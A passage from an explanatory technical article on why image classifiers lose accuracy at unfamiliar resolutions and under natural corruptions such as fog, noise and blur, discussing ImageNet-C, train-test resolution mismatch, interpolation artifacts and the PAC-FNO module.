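# Image classifiers under resolution changes and natural corruptions, and single models meant to handle both

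## What counts as a change of resolution or a natural corruption?

Image classification assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or car models. Classifiers are usually neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and the usual test is ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most published accuracies come from clean photographs scaled to one fixed size, commonly 224×224 pixels. In practice, classifiers also receive images of a distant animal 30 pixels wide or a road in fog, and uploads that a phone has heavily compressed. They are less accurate on such images, often much less.

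Engineers can train the network further on degraded images (fine-tuning), keep a separate network for each condition, or repair the image first, for instance with a super-resolution model, which produces a larger, sharper image from a small one. *PAC-FNO* (Jeon, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes one small module for both resolution changes and natural corruptions, placed in front of an existing classifier. This classifier is called the backbone, and the input size it was trained on is the target resolution. The module is a Fourier neural operator. A neural operator is a network whose weights apply unchanged on different sampling grids, and the Fourier kind does this by multiplying the wave components of an image by learned weights.

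### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across its input grid and computes a weighted sum of the values around each position. The weights are the same at every position, so a convolution can run on a grid of any height and width. Some layers move their filters two steps at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. An output position's receptive field is the region of the input that can influence it. The size of this region in pixels depends on the architecture, not on the image's size.

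ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, turns a 224×224 image into a 7×7 grid with 2,048 numbers, or channels, at each position. Global average pooling then averages each channel over the 49 positions. A linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the final grid is 2×2 for a 64-pixel input and 14×14 for a 448-pixel one. Pooling still leaves 2,048 numbers, so the network accepts all these sizes and returns an answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

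Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers compute both values from the current batch of images. At test time, they use averages stored from training, which fit only images with similar statistics.

Vision Transformers instead cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to every other. ViT-B16 uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 14×14 = 196 patches, while a 32×32 image fed in at its own size would give four.

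### Three changes under one name

Suppose a dog spans 112 pixels in the centre of a 224×224-pixel photograph. An experimenter can independently change the amount of real detail, the size of the array that enters the network, and the dog's apparent size, meaning the number of pixels it spans in that array.

| Operation on the photograph | Real samples across the dog | Array fed to the network | Apparent width of the dog |
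|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 224×224 | 112 |
| Shrink to 32 pixels, enlarge back to 224 | 16 | 224×224 | 112 |
| Place on a black canvas of 448×448 | 112 | 448×448 | 112 |
| Cut out the central 112×112, enlarge to 224 | 112 | 224×224 | 224 |
| Shrink to 32 pixels and feed in as it is | 16 | 32×32 | 16 |

The crop also removes the background, so it is a pure change of object size only for the dog, not for the whole image. The last row, which changes everything at once, is what many people picture when they hear "low resolution".

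Experiments support the distinction between the size of the pixel array and the size of the object in it. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained one ResNet-18 on ImageNet pictures of 32×32 pixels and another on the same small pictures enlarged to 224×224. The first reached 45.7% of the accuracy of a network trained on the full 224-pixel images, and the second reached 67.4%, even though enlargement adds no information. Enlarging a picture makes both the array and the object bigger, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of them helped. To separate the two, they placed 32×32 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset at random positions on a black 160×160 canvas. Work was distributed across the network's layers much as it was for the bare 32-pixel photographs, and very differently from how it was for photographs enlarged to 160×160. In this experiment, the distribution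 therefore depended on the size of the object and hardly at all on the size of the array.

The same confusion occurs outside classification. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) compares brain measurements with the activations of networks trained at 32 pixels. With detail held at the 32-pixel level, a conventionally trained network's match to the first visual area fell from 0.046 at an input size of 32 pixels to between 0.014 and 0.016 at every larger size. If the larger images had also contained more detail, the drop might have been attributed to that detail.

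In resize-and-feed, the baseline that Jeon and colleagues label "Resize", the tester interpolates a small image up to the target resolution and gives it to an unchanged classifier. This is the second row of the table, where the image loses detail but the array and the object stay the same size. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) also simulate low resolution this way in *LR0.FM*, for 66 backbones that link images with text. Touvron and colleagues instead feed the network arrays of different sizes. "64-pixel results" from two papers can therefore come from quite different inputs.

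Resolutions can also be seen or unseen, depending on whether they were used in training. Jeon and colleagues trained most backbones on images of 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels. They also tested at the unseen resolutions of 28, 56 and 112 pixels.

### Detail as waves

"Real detail" can be defined exactly in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, called Fourier modes, each with its own frequency, direction, amplitude and phase. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves represent edges and texture.

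A single row of eight pixels is enough to show what shrinking does. Let the brightness, measured from mid-grey, follow a cosine with three full cycles across the row:

1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71

Keeping only every second pixel leaves the values 1, 0, −1, 0, which are exactly those of a cosine with one cycle across the row, a slower wave that was not in the original picture. A full cycle needs at least two pixels, so eight pixels can represent at most four cycles and four pixels at most two. This limit of half a cycle per pixel is the Nyquist frequency. The three-cycle wave is above the shorter row's limit, so it folds back to 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. This effect is called aliasing, and in photographs it appears as moiré fringes, jagged diagonal edges or false colour, according to IEEE's *Image sampling*.

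Removing the fast waves before discarding pixels prevents this. In the example, a low-pass filter, which lets only slow waves through, would leave four pixels of plain mid-grey, losing the detail without replacing it with anything false.

A 224×224 image can hold up to 112 cycles across its width, and a 32×32 image only 16. The small image has 1,024 values per colour channel, one forty-ninth of the large image's 50,176. No interpolation can recover the missing detail from the small image alone. Trigonometric interpolation, for example, sets the missing high frequencies to zero and transforms back, which gives a larger, smooth image with no new content.

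Everyday methods of enlargement only approximate this, and the choice among them can affect accuracy so much that a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one the testers used. Jeon and colleagues enlarged 32-pixel ImageNet images to 224 pixels and gave them to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters. It classified 34.5% correctly with bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through neighbouring pixels, but only 0.9% with nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats each pixel as a flat block. The blocks' hard edges add fast waves that the scene never contained, which probably explains the lower accuracy.

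### ImageNet-C

A natural corruption is a change to an image, such as fog, sensor noise, camera shake or JPEG compression, that nobody designed to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to these changes as the classifier's average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the world. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's accuracy in the worst case, when an attacker makes the most damaging small change they can find for that particular classifier.

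ImageNet-C measures the average by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This makes 75 altered versions of each photograph and 3.75 million images in all. The benchmark also provides one extra corruption per group, so that researchers can tune their methods without using the 15 test corruptions. The table gives the corruption errors, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 trained only on clean images.

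| Group | Test corruptions, with ResNet-50's corruption error | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic distortion 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | Saturation |

These images are somewhat less natural than the name suggests, since a program generates all of them. Each of the five severity levels is a fixed setting. In the software package YAMLE's copy of the code, the strength of Gaussian noise for 64-pixel images rises from 0.04 at the lowest level to 0.18 at the highest. Some corruptions also vary at random, so the fog differs from image to image. Later benchmarks try to be more realistic. For example, ImageNet-3DCC uses the three-dimensional geometry of the scene, according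 to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023).

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

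and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. ResNet-50's fog value of 66 means that it makes 66% as many errors in fog as AlexNet does, not that it gets 66% of foggy images wrong. Its mCE is 76.7. AlexNet has 100 by construction, and a worse network can exceed that: SqueezeNet, a very small one, has 104.4.

A low mCE can reflect a classifier that is more accurate on clean and corrupted images alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, and so compares how much corruption raises each network's error. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, which means that corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though it makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images.

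Differences in images and metrics affect comparisons between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different pipelines to produce the corrupted images. The dataset's makers strongly prefer their stored JPEG files to newly computed corruptions, according to a README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Those files are lightly JPEG-compressed, so an image from the Gaussian noise set has been corrupted by both noise and compression. Jeon and colleagues report top-1 accuracy for each corruption rather than mCE, and their "ImageNet-C/P" combines the 15 test corruptions with the four extras.

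Some corruptions overlap with changes of resolution. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe pixelation as the result of enlarging a low-resolution image, so it is equivalent to resizing a small image with blocky interpolation before feeding it to the classifier. Blur removes fine detail while the image and the objects in it stay the same size, much as shrinking an image and enlarging it again does. Fog and sensor noise have no equivalent change of resolution. The standard corrupted images, as TensorFlow distributes them, are 224×224 pixels, so testing corruption and low resolution together requires shrinking them further. The order of corrupting and shrinking matters, because shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels and so removes some of the noise.

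### Points, ratios and losses

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. Relative accuracy is a model's accuracy on degraded images divided by its accuracy at the target resolution. Jeon and colleagues' results for an unchanged ConvNeXt-Tiny show how much the two measures can differ. All ratios here divide by the clean 224-pixel accuracy of 82.5%.

| Input to ConvNeXt-Tiny | Top-1 accuracy | Loss in percentage points | Relative accuracy | Relative loss |
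|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 224 pixels | 82.5% | – | 100% | – |
| Fog, 224 pixels | 58.4% | 24.1 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| Clean, 32 pixels enlarged to 224 | 34.5% | 48.0 | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| Fog, 32 pixels enlarged to 224 | 10.8% | 71.7 | 13.1% | 86.9% |

The introduction to *PAC-FNO* reports that accuracy decreases by 58% for small images and 87% for small foggy ones. These are relative losses. The network still classifies 34.5% of clean small images correctly, whereas reading the 58% as percentage points would give 24.5%.

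Whether low resolution and corruptions make each other worse can depend on how the loss in accuracy is measured. Fog costs 24.1 points at full resolution and 23.7 at 32 pixels, so in points the two losses simply add up. In ratios, fog does more damage at low resolution, because the network keeps 71% of its fog-free accuracy at full resolution but only 31% at 32 pixels. Any claim that low resolution and fog compound each other therefore needs to specify the measure.

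Relative accuracy is also misleading when a model does poorly even at full resolution. Pathak and colleagues give the example of ALBEF, a model trained on images and text, which scores 2.7% on full-size images and 1% on 16-pixel images from a dataset of 100 aircraft types. Guessing would also score 1%, yet ALBEF's relative accuracy is 37%, among the higher scores in their benchmark. They correct for this by multiplying relative accuracy by $1 - e^{-200\,d^2}$, where $d$ is the gap between full-resolution accuracy and chance, written as a fraction. For ALBEF, $d$ is 0.017, which reduces the 37% to about 2%. For ConvNeXt-Tiny on ImageNet, $d$ is 0.82 and the factor is almost exactly 1, so its relative accuracy stays at 41.8%.

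## Why do classifiers lose accuracy at resolutions they were not trained on?

The causes depend on how the small image reaches the network. If it is fed in at its own size, the input has fewer pixels, smaller objects and less detail. Enlarging it first (resize-and-feed) restores the usual input and object sizes, but the detail is still missing and the enlargement adds artifacts.

Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops of ImageNet photographs, then tested it on inputs of different sizes without changing the network.

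| Input size in pixels | Top-1 accuracy, % | Change from 224 pixels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 | −47.6 |
| 128 | 65.4 | −11.6 |
| 224 | 77.0 | – |
| 256 | 78.0 | +1.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 | +1.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 | +1.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 | +0.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 | −0.4 |

Lost detail can explain part of the fall in accuracy at 64 pixels, but not the decline beyond 288 pixels, where the images contain at least as much detail as at 224.

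### How much is lost detail?

Training a network on small images shows how much of the accuracy loss remains when training and test sizes match. Touvron and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50s at several image sizes and tested each across the range. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Tested at | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
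| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

The network trained at 64 pixels classifies 63.2% of 64-pixel images correctly, so those images contain enough information for at least that accuracy. The network trained at 224 pixels classifies only 29.4% of them correctly, 47.6 points below its accuracy at 224 pixels. Training at 64 pixels avoids 33.8 points of that loss. The other 13.8 points reflect both the missing detail and the smaller internal grids, on which the network does less computation. By this estimate, the mismatch between training and test resolution lowers accuracy more than twice as much as the small image size itself.

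Accuracy also falls when test images have a higher resolution than the training images. The network trained at 64 pixels correctly classifies only 13.0% of 448-pixel images, although they contain far more detail than its training images.

The effect of missing detail depends on what distinguishes the classes. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny on five specialised datasets and tested it on 32-pixel images enlarged to 224 pixels. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 48.1% on photographs of 101 dishes, and from 79.7% to 2.8%, little better than guessing, on 100 types of aircraft. The two datasets have almost the same number of classes, so the gap is probably because colour and coarse texture identify many dishes, while similar aircraft differ in small parts. The drops for flowers (95.9% to 47.6%), pet breeds (93.7% to 36.4%) and car models (91.5% to 22.5%) were between these two.

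Lower resolution doesn't make every photograph harder to classify. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared ResNet-18 networks trained separately at different image sizes. The 192-pixel network was right and the 96-pixel network wrong on 12.5% of validation images, while the reverse was true for 5.2%. They read this as evidence that the two sizes complement each other. Some of the 5.2% is probably ordinary disagreement between separately trained networks, which would also occur if both used the same size.

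### Random crops enlarge objects in training

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so an object that moves across the image produces the same responses in a new place. This does not hold when the object changes size. A filter that responds to an eye 20 pixels wide may not respond to one 10 pixels wide, so the network has to learn each size from examples. Accuracy therefore depends on the sizes of objects in the training images, and Touvron and colleagues show that the way images are usually prepared makes these sizes systematically different from those at test time.

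Suppose an object of width $R$ stands at distance $Z$ from a camera. Its image is $r = fR/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Most cameras have a field of view between 40° and 60°, so for a square photograph of $H \times H$ pixels, $f$ is roughly proportional to $H$, with $f = kH$ and $k$ close to 1. The object therefore spans $r = kHr_1$ pixels in the original photograph, where $r_1 = R/Z$.

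In training, the software usually cuts out a random part of the photograph and scales it to a fixed size. The standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, chooses a region whose area is a fraction $\sigma^2$ of the whole, drawn uniformly between 0.08 and 1. If the region is square, its side is $\sigma H$. Scaling it to $K_{\text{train}}$ pixels multiplies every length by $K_{\text{train}}/(\sigma H)$, so the object's width becomes

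$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{K_{\text{train}}}{\sigma H}\cdot kHr_1 = \frac{kK_{\text{train}}}{\sigma}\,r_1 .$$

At test time, the software scales the whole photograph so that its shorter side has $K_{\text{image}}$ pixels, and then cuts out the centre. The cut doesn't change the object's size, so only the scaling counts:

$$r_{\text{test}} = \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{H}\cdot kHr_1 = kK_{\text{image}}\,r_1 .$$

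The size of the original photograph has dropped out of both expressions. Dividing the second by the first also removes the camera and the object:

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma\,\frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}} .$$

Common settings are $K_{\text{image}} = 256$ and $K_{\text{train}} = 224$, a ratio of about 1.14. What remains is the mean of $\sigma$. Because $u = \sigma^2$ is uniform between 0.08 and 1,

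$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma] = \frac{1}{0.92}\int_{0.08}^{1}\sqrt{u}\,du = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-0.08^{3/2}}{0.92} \approx 0.71 .$$

The expected ratio is therefore 0.71 × 1.14, or about 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues give as roughly 0.80. On average, an object is about a fifth smaller at test time than in training. For the tightest crops, where $\sigma$ is 0.28, it is only a third as large as in training.

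For example, a dog might be 250 pixels wide in a 500×500 photograph. The test procedure scales the photograph to 256×256, which makes the dog 128 pixels wide. A training crop that covers a quarter of the photograph's area is 250 pixels on each side. If the dog just fits inside the crop, it is 224 pixels wide after the crop is scaled to 224×224. The ratio of the dog's test width to its training width is 128/224 = 0.57, the same as 0.5 × 1.14.

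According to the derivation, the test image should be larger by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25 to restore the training sizes, which means 280 pixels for a network trained at 224. In the first table, the best of the tested sizes for that network was 288 pixels. The networks trained at 64, 128 and 384 pixels also did best at a test size larger than their training size.

This alone doesn't establish the explanation, because a larger test image also contains more detail. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained more networks on random crops of fixed size, without the random zoom. The network trained at 224 pixels did best at 256, where it gained 0.6 points over its training size. The original network had gained 1.4 points at 288. They conclude that the random zoom is the main cause. It doesn't seem to be the only one, since a network trained without the zoom at 128 pixels still gained 1.6 points at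 160. Extra detail may account for the rest.

In the same experiment, the network trained without random zoom was 2.9 points less accurate at 384 pixels than at 224, while the network trained with it was 0.7 points more accurate. At 64 pixels, both lost about 47 points. The zoom crops only enlarge objects relative to the whole photograph, so they teach a network to tolerate larger objects but not smaller ones.

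Wang and colleagues also used the object-size account to predict how training on both 96- and 224-pixel images would affect accuracy at each resolution. Adding 96-pixel images to a 224-pixel network's training makes the average training object smaller and closer to the test size at 224 pixels, so accuracy there should rise. Adding 224-pixel images to a 96-pixel network's training moves the average object size further from the test size, so accuracy at 96 pixels should fall. In their ResNet-18, joint training raised accuracy by 1.6 points at 224 pixels and lowered it by 0.8 points at 96. The gain is weaker evidence for the account than the loss, because more varied training images can also improve accuracy in general.

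Software for training classifiers now uses this finding. The ConvNeXt-Tiny in TorchVision, PyTorch's library of vision models, was trained on 176-pixel crops for testing at 224 pixels, according to the recipe that Jeon and colleagues reproduce. With photographs scaled to 232 pixels, the expected ratio is 0.71 × 232/176, or about 0.93. For this backbone, "target resolution" therefore means the intended 224 pixels rather than the 176 pixels of the training crops.

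### Pooling over fewer positions

ResNet-50's global average pooling covers a 7×7 grid for 224-pixel images but only a 2×2 grid for 64-pixel images. The preceding layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so the average is zero only if every value in the grid is zero. This is much more likely with four values than with 49.

Touvron and colleagues measured how the pooled values change with resolution on the ImageNet validation images. At 224 pixels, 0.5% of the values were zero, compared with 29.8% at 64 pixels. The share above 2 also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because an average over fewer positions varies more. At 448 pixels, the values were less often zero and less spread out than at 224. The final linear layer learned its weights on averages over 49 positions, so at other sizes its inputs are distributed differently from those it was fitted to.

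If positions were independent and each were zero with probability 0.74, four positions would all be zero 30% of the time, and 49 positions less than once in a million. The measured rate for 49 positions is much higher, at 0.5%, because neighbouring positions respond to the same parts of the scene and tend to be zero together.

Correcting the change in statistics did little to restore accuracy at 64 pixels. Touvron and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of pooled values and rescaled them to match the distribution at 224 pixels, but accuracy stayed at 29.4%. Matching each channel separately, one step earlier in the network, gave 29.8%. Fine-tuning the last layers on 64-pixel images gave 41.7%, compared with 63.2% for a network trained at 64 pixels throughout. Fine-tuning therefore recovered 12.3 of the 33.8 points lost to the mismatch. The other 21.5 are probably due to the earlier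 layers, whose filters learned to respond to larger objects.

The means and standard deviations that batch normalisation stored in those earlier layers during training also no longer fit when the resolution changes. Wang and colleagues therefore store separate normalisation values for each input size, but use the same convolution filters for all sizes.

Borders have a smaller effect. When Touvron and colleagues increased the input one pixel at a time, accuracy dropped just after multiples of 32, most visibly after 256. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, which divides the side by 32, so the final grid gains a row and a column at these points. Some layers also ignore a strip along the edge when the input size doesn't fit the filters' step lengths. Accuracy at some sizes can therefore be slightly low for reasons unrelated to the picture's content.

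### Patches and positions in vision transformers

A Vision Transformer keeps the same number of patches through its layers, but that number depends on the input size. ViT-B16 splits a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, a 64-pixel image into 16, and a 448-pixel image into 784. Each patch stays the same size in pixels, so it covers a larger part of the object in a small image.

Attention ignores the order of the patches, so the network also needs information about their positions. The original design learns one vector for each of the 196 positions, called a position embedding, and adds it to the patch at that position. A grid of 784 patches has more positions than there are learned vectors. The usual remedy is to interpolate the 14×14 grid of vectors to the new size, which produces vectors that the network never used in training. Many newer transformers instead calculate position information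 from each patch's coordinates, which can be done for any grid, though the results may fall outside the range covered by training.

The patch count also affects attention directly. Each patch collects a weighted average over all patches, with weights that sum to one, so adding patches spreads the weight more thinly. *Res-Bench* (2025) tried to separate this effect from lost detail in models that answer questions about images. It surrounded 224- and 448-pixel images with black pixels, which adds patches but no information. Moderate padding improved performance, though enlarging the images with a super-resolution model helped more. The paper suggests that a larger share of visual input makes the model rely more on the picture and less on prior knowledge. That explanation applies to models that process text alongside the image, so an ordinary classifier might not benefit.

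Recent transformers work well on inputs larger than usual. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are encoders from Meta that learn image features without labels, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tests both at several sizes.

| ImageNet top-1 accuracy, % | About 256 px | About 384 px | About 512 px | About 768 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 78.8 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 84.6 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
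| DINOv3-S | 77.3 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3-L | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

These numbers barely change across sizes, but each size has a different classifier because the experimenters trained a new linear layer on each frozen encoder for every size. Retraining that layer removes any mismatch at the end of the network.

Results are less favourable without a newly trained layer. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) classifies each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space, and finds that DINOv3's accuracy is best around 192 to 256 pixels and declines at higher resolutions. This is compatible with the earlier result if the features change with size in a way that a newly trained layer can correct. *DINOv3* (2025) reports such a drift, but only at very large sizes. The features of a small model stay consistent between 896×512 and 3584×2048 pixels, and those of a larger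 one barely start to drift at 7168×4096.

### When the image is enlarged first

In resize-and-feed, grid sizes, patch counts and object sizes stay the same as at the target resolution, so only lost detail and the effects of interpolation remain as causes of accuracy loss. Jeon and colleagues tested four backbones trained on ImageNet-1k this way. They made the small images with bilinear interpolation and enlarged them with bicubic interpolation, which gave the best results.

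| Backbone | Top-1 accuracy at 32 / 64 / 128 px, % | At target resolution, % | Relative accuracy at 32 / 64 / 128 px, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.1 / 50.5 / 65.5 | 69.8 | 31.7 / 72.4 / 93.9 |
| Inception-V3 | 22.0 / 53.9 / 71.8 | 77.3 | 28.5 / 69.8 / 92.9 |
| ViT-B16 | 47.4 / 68.9 / 78.1 | 81.1 | 58.5 / 85.0 / 96.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.5 / 64.9 / 77.3 | 82.5 | 41.8 / 78.6 / 93.6 |

The ratios in the last column are recalculated from the paper's accuracies, because several of its printed ratios don't match them. For ViT-B16 at 128 pixels, the paper prints 69.37%, which looks like 96.37% with the first two digits swapped. Its three ratios for ConvNeXt-Tiny are slightly too high, and all fit a full-resolution accuracy of about 82.1% instead of 82.5%. For Inception-V3 at 32 pixels, it prints 33.69%, and no single full-resolution accuracy reproduces the model's three printed ratios.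 The ratios in a later table in the same appendix agree with the recalculated ones to within about 0.1 points.

Enlarging images before classifying them preserves much of the accuracy at moderate sizes. ResNet-18 keeps 72% of its accuracy on enlarged 64-pixel images, whereas Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 keeps 38% when it receives 64-pixel images directly. The networks and pipelines differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the benefit of enlarging, but its direction is consistent with mismatch causing a large share of the loss when images aren't enlarged.

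At 32 pixels, ViT-B16 keeps 58% of its accuracy and Inception-V3 keeps 28%, even though their full-resolution accuracies are less than four points apart. High accuracy at full resolution is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at low resolution. The table doesn't show whether the transformer architecture causes the difference, since the training recipes also differ and images have to be enlarged further for Inception-V3, to 299 pixels.

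Interpolation itself can do more damage than the loss of detail. Jeon and colleagues compared five methods on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Enlargement to 224 pixels | From 32 px | From 64 px | From 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.9 | 18.2 | 58.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour, "exact" variant | 0.9 | 18.3 | 58.3 |
| Area averaging | 0.9 | 34.9 | 74.4 |
| Bilinear | 29.5 | 60.4 | 77.0 |
| Bicubic | 34.5 | 64.9 | 77.3 |

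A 128-pixel image enlarged in blocks gives lower accuracy than a 64-pixel image enlarged smoothly, although the 128-pixel image has four times as many pixels. When a 32-pixel image is enlarged to 224 pixels, area averaging gives the same result as nearest-neighbour enlargement, because 224 is exactly seven times 32 and each new pixel lies within a single old one. From 64 pixels the factor is 3.5, so some new pixels overlap more than one old pixel, and averaging softens the edges slightly.

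In Fourier terms, common methods of enlarging an image weaken its real waves and add false ones. For example, if a row of 32 pixels contains a wave of 10 cycles, enlarging it to 224 pixels should ideally produce only the same 10 cycles at full strength. Nearest-neighbour enlargement keeps the wave at 85% of its strength, but adds a false wave of 32 − 10 = 22 cycles at 39%, along with fainter ones at higher frequencies. Bilinear interpolation keeps 72% of the real wave and reduces the false one to 15%. Bicubic interpolation keeps about 90% and reduces the false one to about 10%.

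Bicubic interpolation is thus better than bilinear on both counts, and it gives higher accuracy. Nearest-neighbour enlargement preserves more of the real wave than bilinear but gives far lower accuracy. This suggests that false detail harms ConvNeXt-Tiny more than blur does. Jeon and colleagues compared the methods only on that network, so others may be less sensitive.

### Have newer encoders reduced the loss?

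These four backbones are from 2022 or earlier. Encoders trained on far larger collections of images lose much less accuracy at 64 pixels and somewhat less at 32, but they still lose most of it at 16. The broadest evidence comes from *LR0.FM*, in which Pathak and colleagues applied resize-and-feed to their 66 encoders on 15 datasets. These encoders were trained on pairs of images and captions, and classify an image by comparing it with the text of each class name, without training on the dataset being tested. Their accuracy began to fall at 64 pixels and fell more steeply below 32.

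Four of the encoders show what has helped. The table gives relative accuracy, averaged over the 15 datasets.

| Encoder | Parameters, millions | 16 px | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 102 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 70.2 | 92.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 150 | 21.0 | 53.0 | 83.4 | 96.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 | 25.7 | 63.4 | 87.1 | 97.1 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 | 150 | 38.0 | 74.4 | 92.4 | 98.4 |

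OpenAI trained the three CLIP models on the same 400 million pairs, so the difference between them isn't due to their training data. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer of broadly similar size raised relative accuracy at 32 pixels from 33% to 53%, and a larger transformer raised it to 63%. EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 is no larger than CLIP ViT-B/16 but reaches 74%. This improvement isn't due to data alone, because EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 has a different architecture and training method as well as up to two billion training pairs. Its average absolute accuracy is 69.6% at 224 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16.

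More training data doesn't reliably help. Pathak and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and the number of training pairs. SigLIP, trained on ten billion pairs, did worse than expected for that much data. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection, generally did better than those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. Jeon and colleagues tested a ViT-B16 trained only on ImageNet-1k, and it kept 58% of its ImageNet accuracy at 32 pixels. CLIP ViT-B/16 kept 53% over a different, more varied set of tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that broad training data alone improves robustness.

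Fine-tuning an encoder and giving it larger inputs are two common ways to improve accuracy on clean images, but both made encoders keep less of their accuracy on small images. At 32 pixels, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 63.4%, while the version that takes 336-pixel images scored 61.1%. Pathak and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that small images must be enlarged more to fit a larger input.

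In these models, the damage starts in the early layers. Pathak and colleagues compared the activations of EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 on small and full-size images and found larger differences in the first layers than in the last. When they added trainable corrections to every layer of the frozen encoder, relative accuracy at 16 pixels rose from 38.0% to 42.4%. Corrections only after the final block raised it to 38.4%. This fits the fixed-input case, where early layers usually detect the kinds of edges and textures that are missing. Many of the mistakes were confusions between similar classes, such as a vulture labelled as a bald eagle, although the paper shows only selected examples and doesn't count them.

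Newer encoders continue to improve at low resolution. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* presents a model with much higher ImageNet accuracy at low resolution than earlier models in its family. Its accuracy is highest at 1,024 pixels.

Many models that chat about images use dynamic resolution, which means that the number of patches varies with the size of the image. Large images also cause problems for these models. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) explains that a model with a limited number of patches has to shrink an image that exceeds the limit, and that a very long sequence of patches can dilute the few that matter.

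As images shrink, models with dynamic resolution stay accurate at first and then lose accuracy quickly. *VisualDeltas* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one such model, on 1,584 questions. Its accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as the images shrank to 40% of their original resolution, then fell to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%, which is close to guessing. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), which uses a different benchmark, the same model scores 8.68% with 64-pixel images. LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, which first scales every image to a fixed size, declined more gradually. The paper's explanation is that the fixed size preserves the main structures of the image, which would match the advantage older classifiers get from enlarging images first. The two models also differ in size, training data and language component, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the input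 method.

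## Why do weather, noise, blur and compression lower accuracy?

Most corruptions leave the image and its objects at their original size. They weaken some of the image's spatial frequencies or add ones that don't belong to the scene, and each corruption affects a different range. A classifier loses more accuracy when it relies on the affected frequencies.

### What each corruption does to the spectrum

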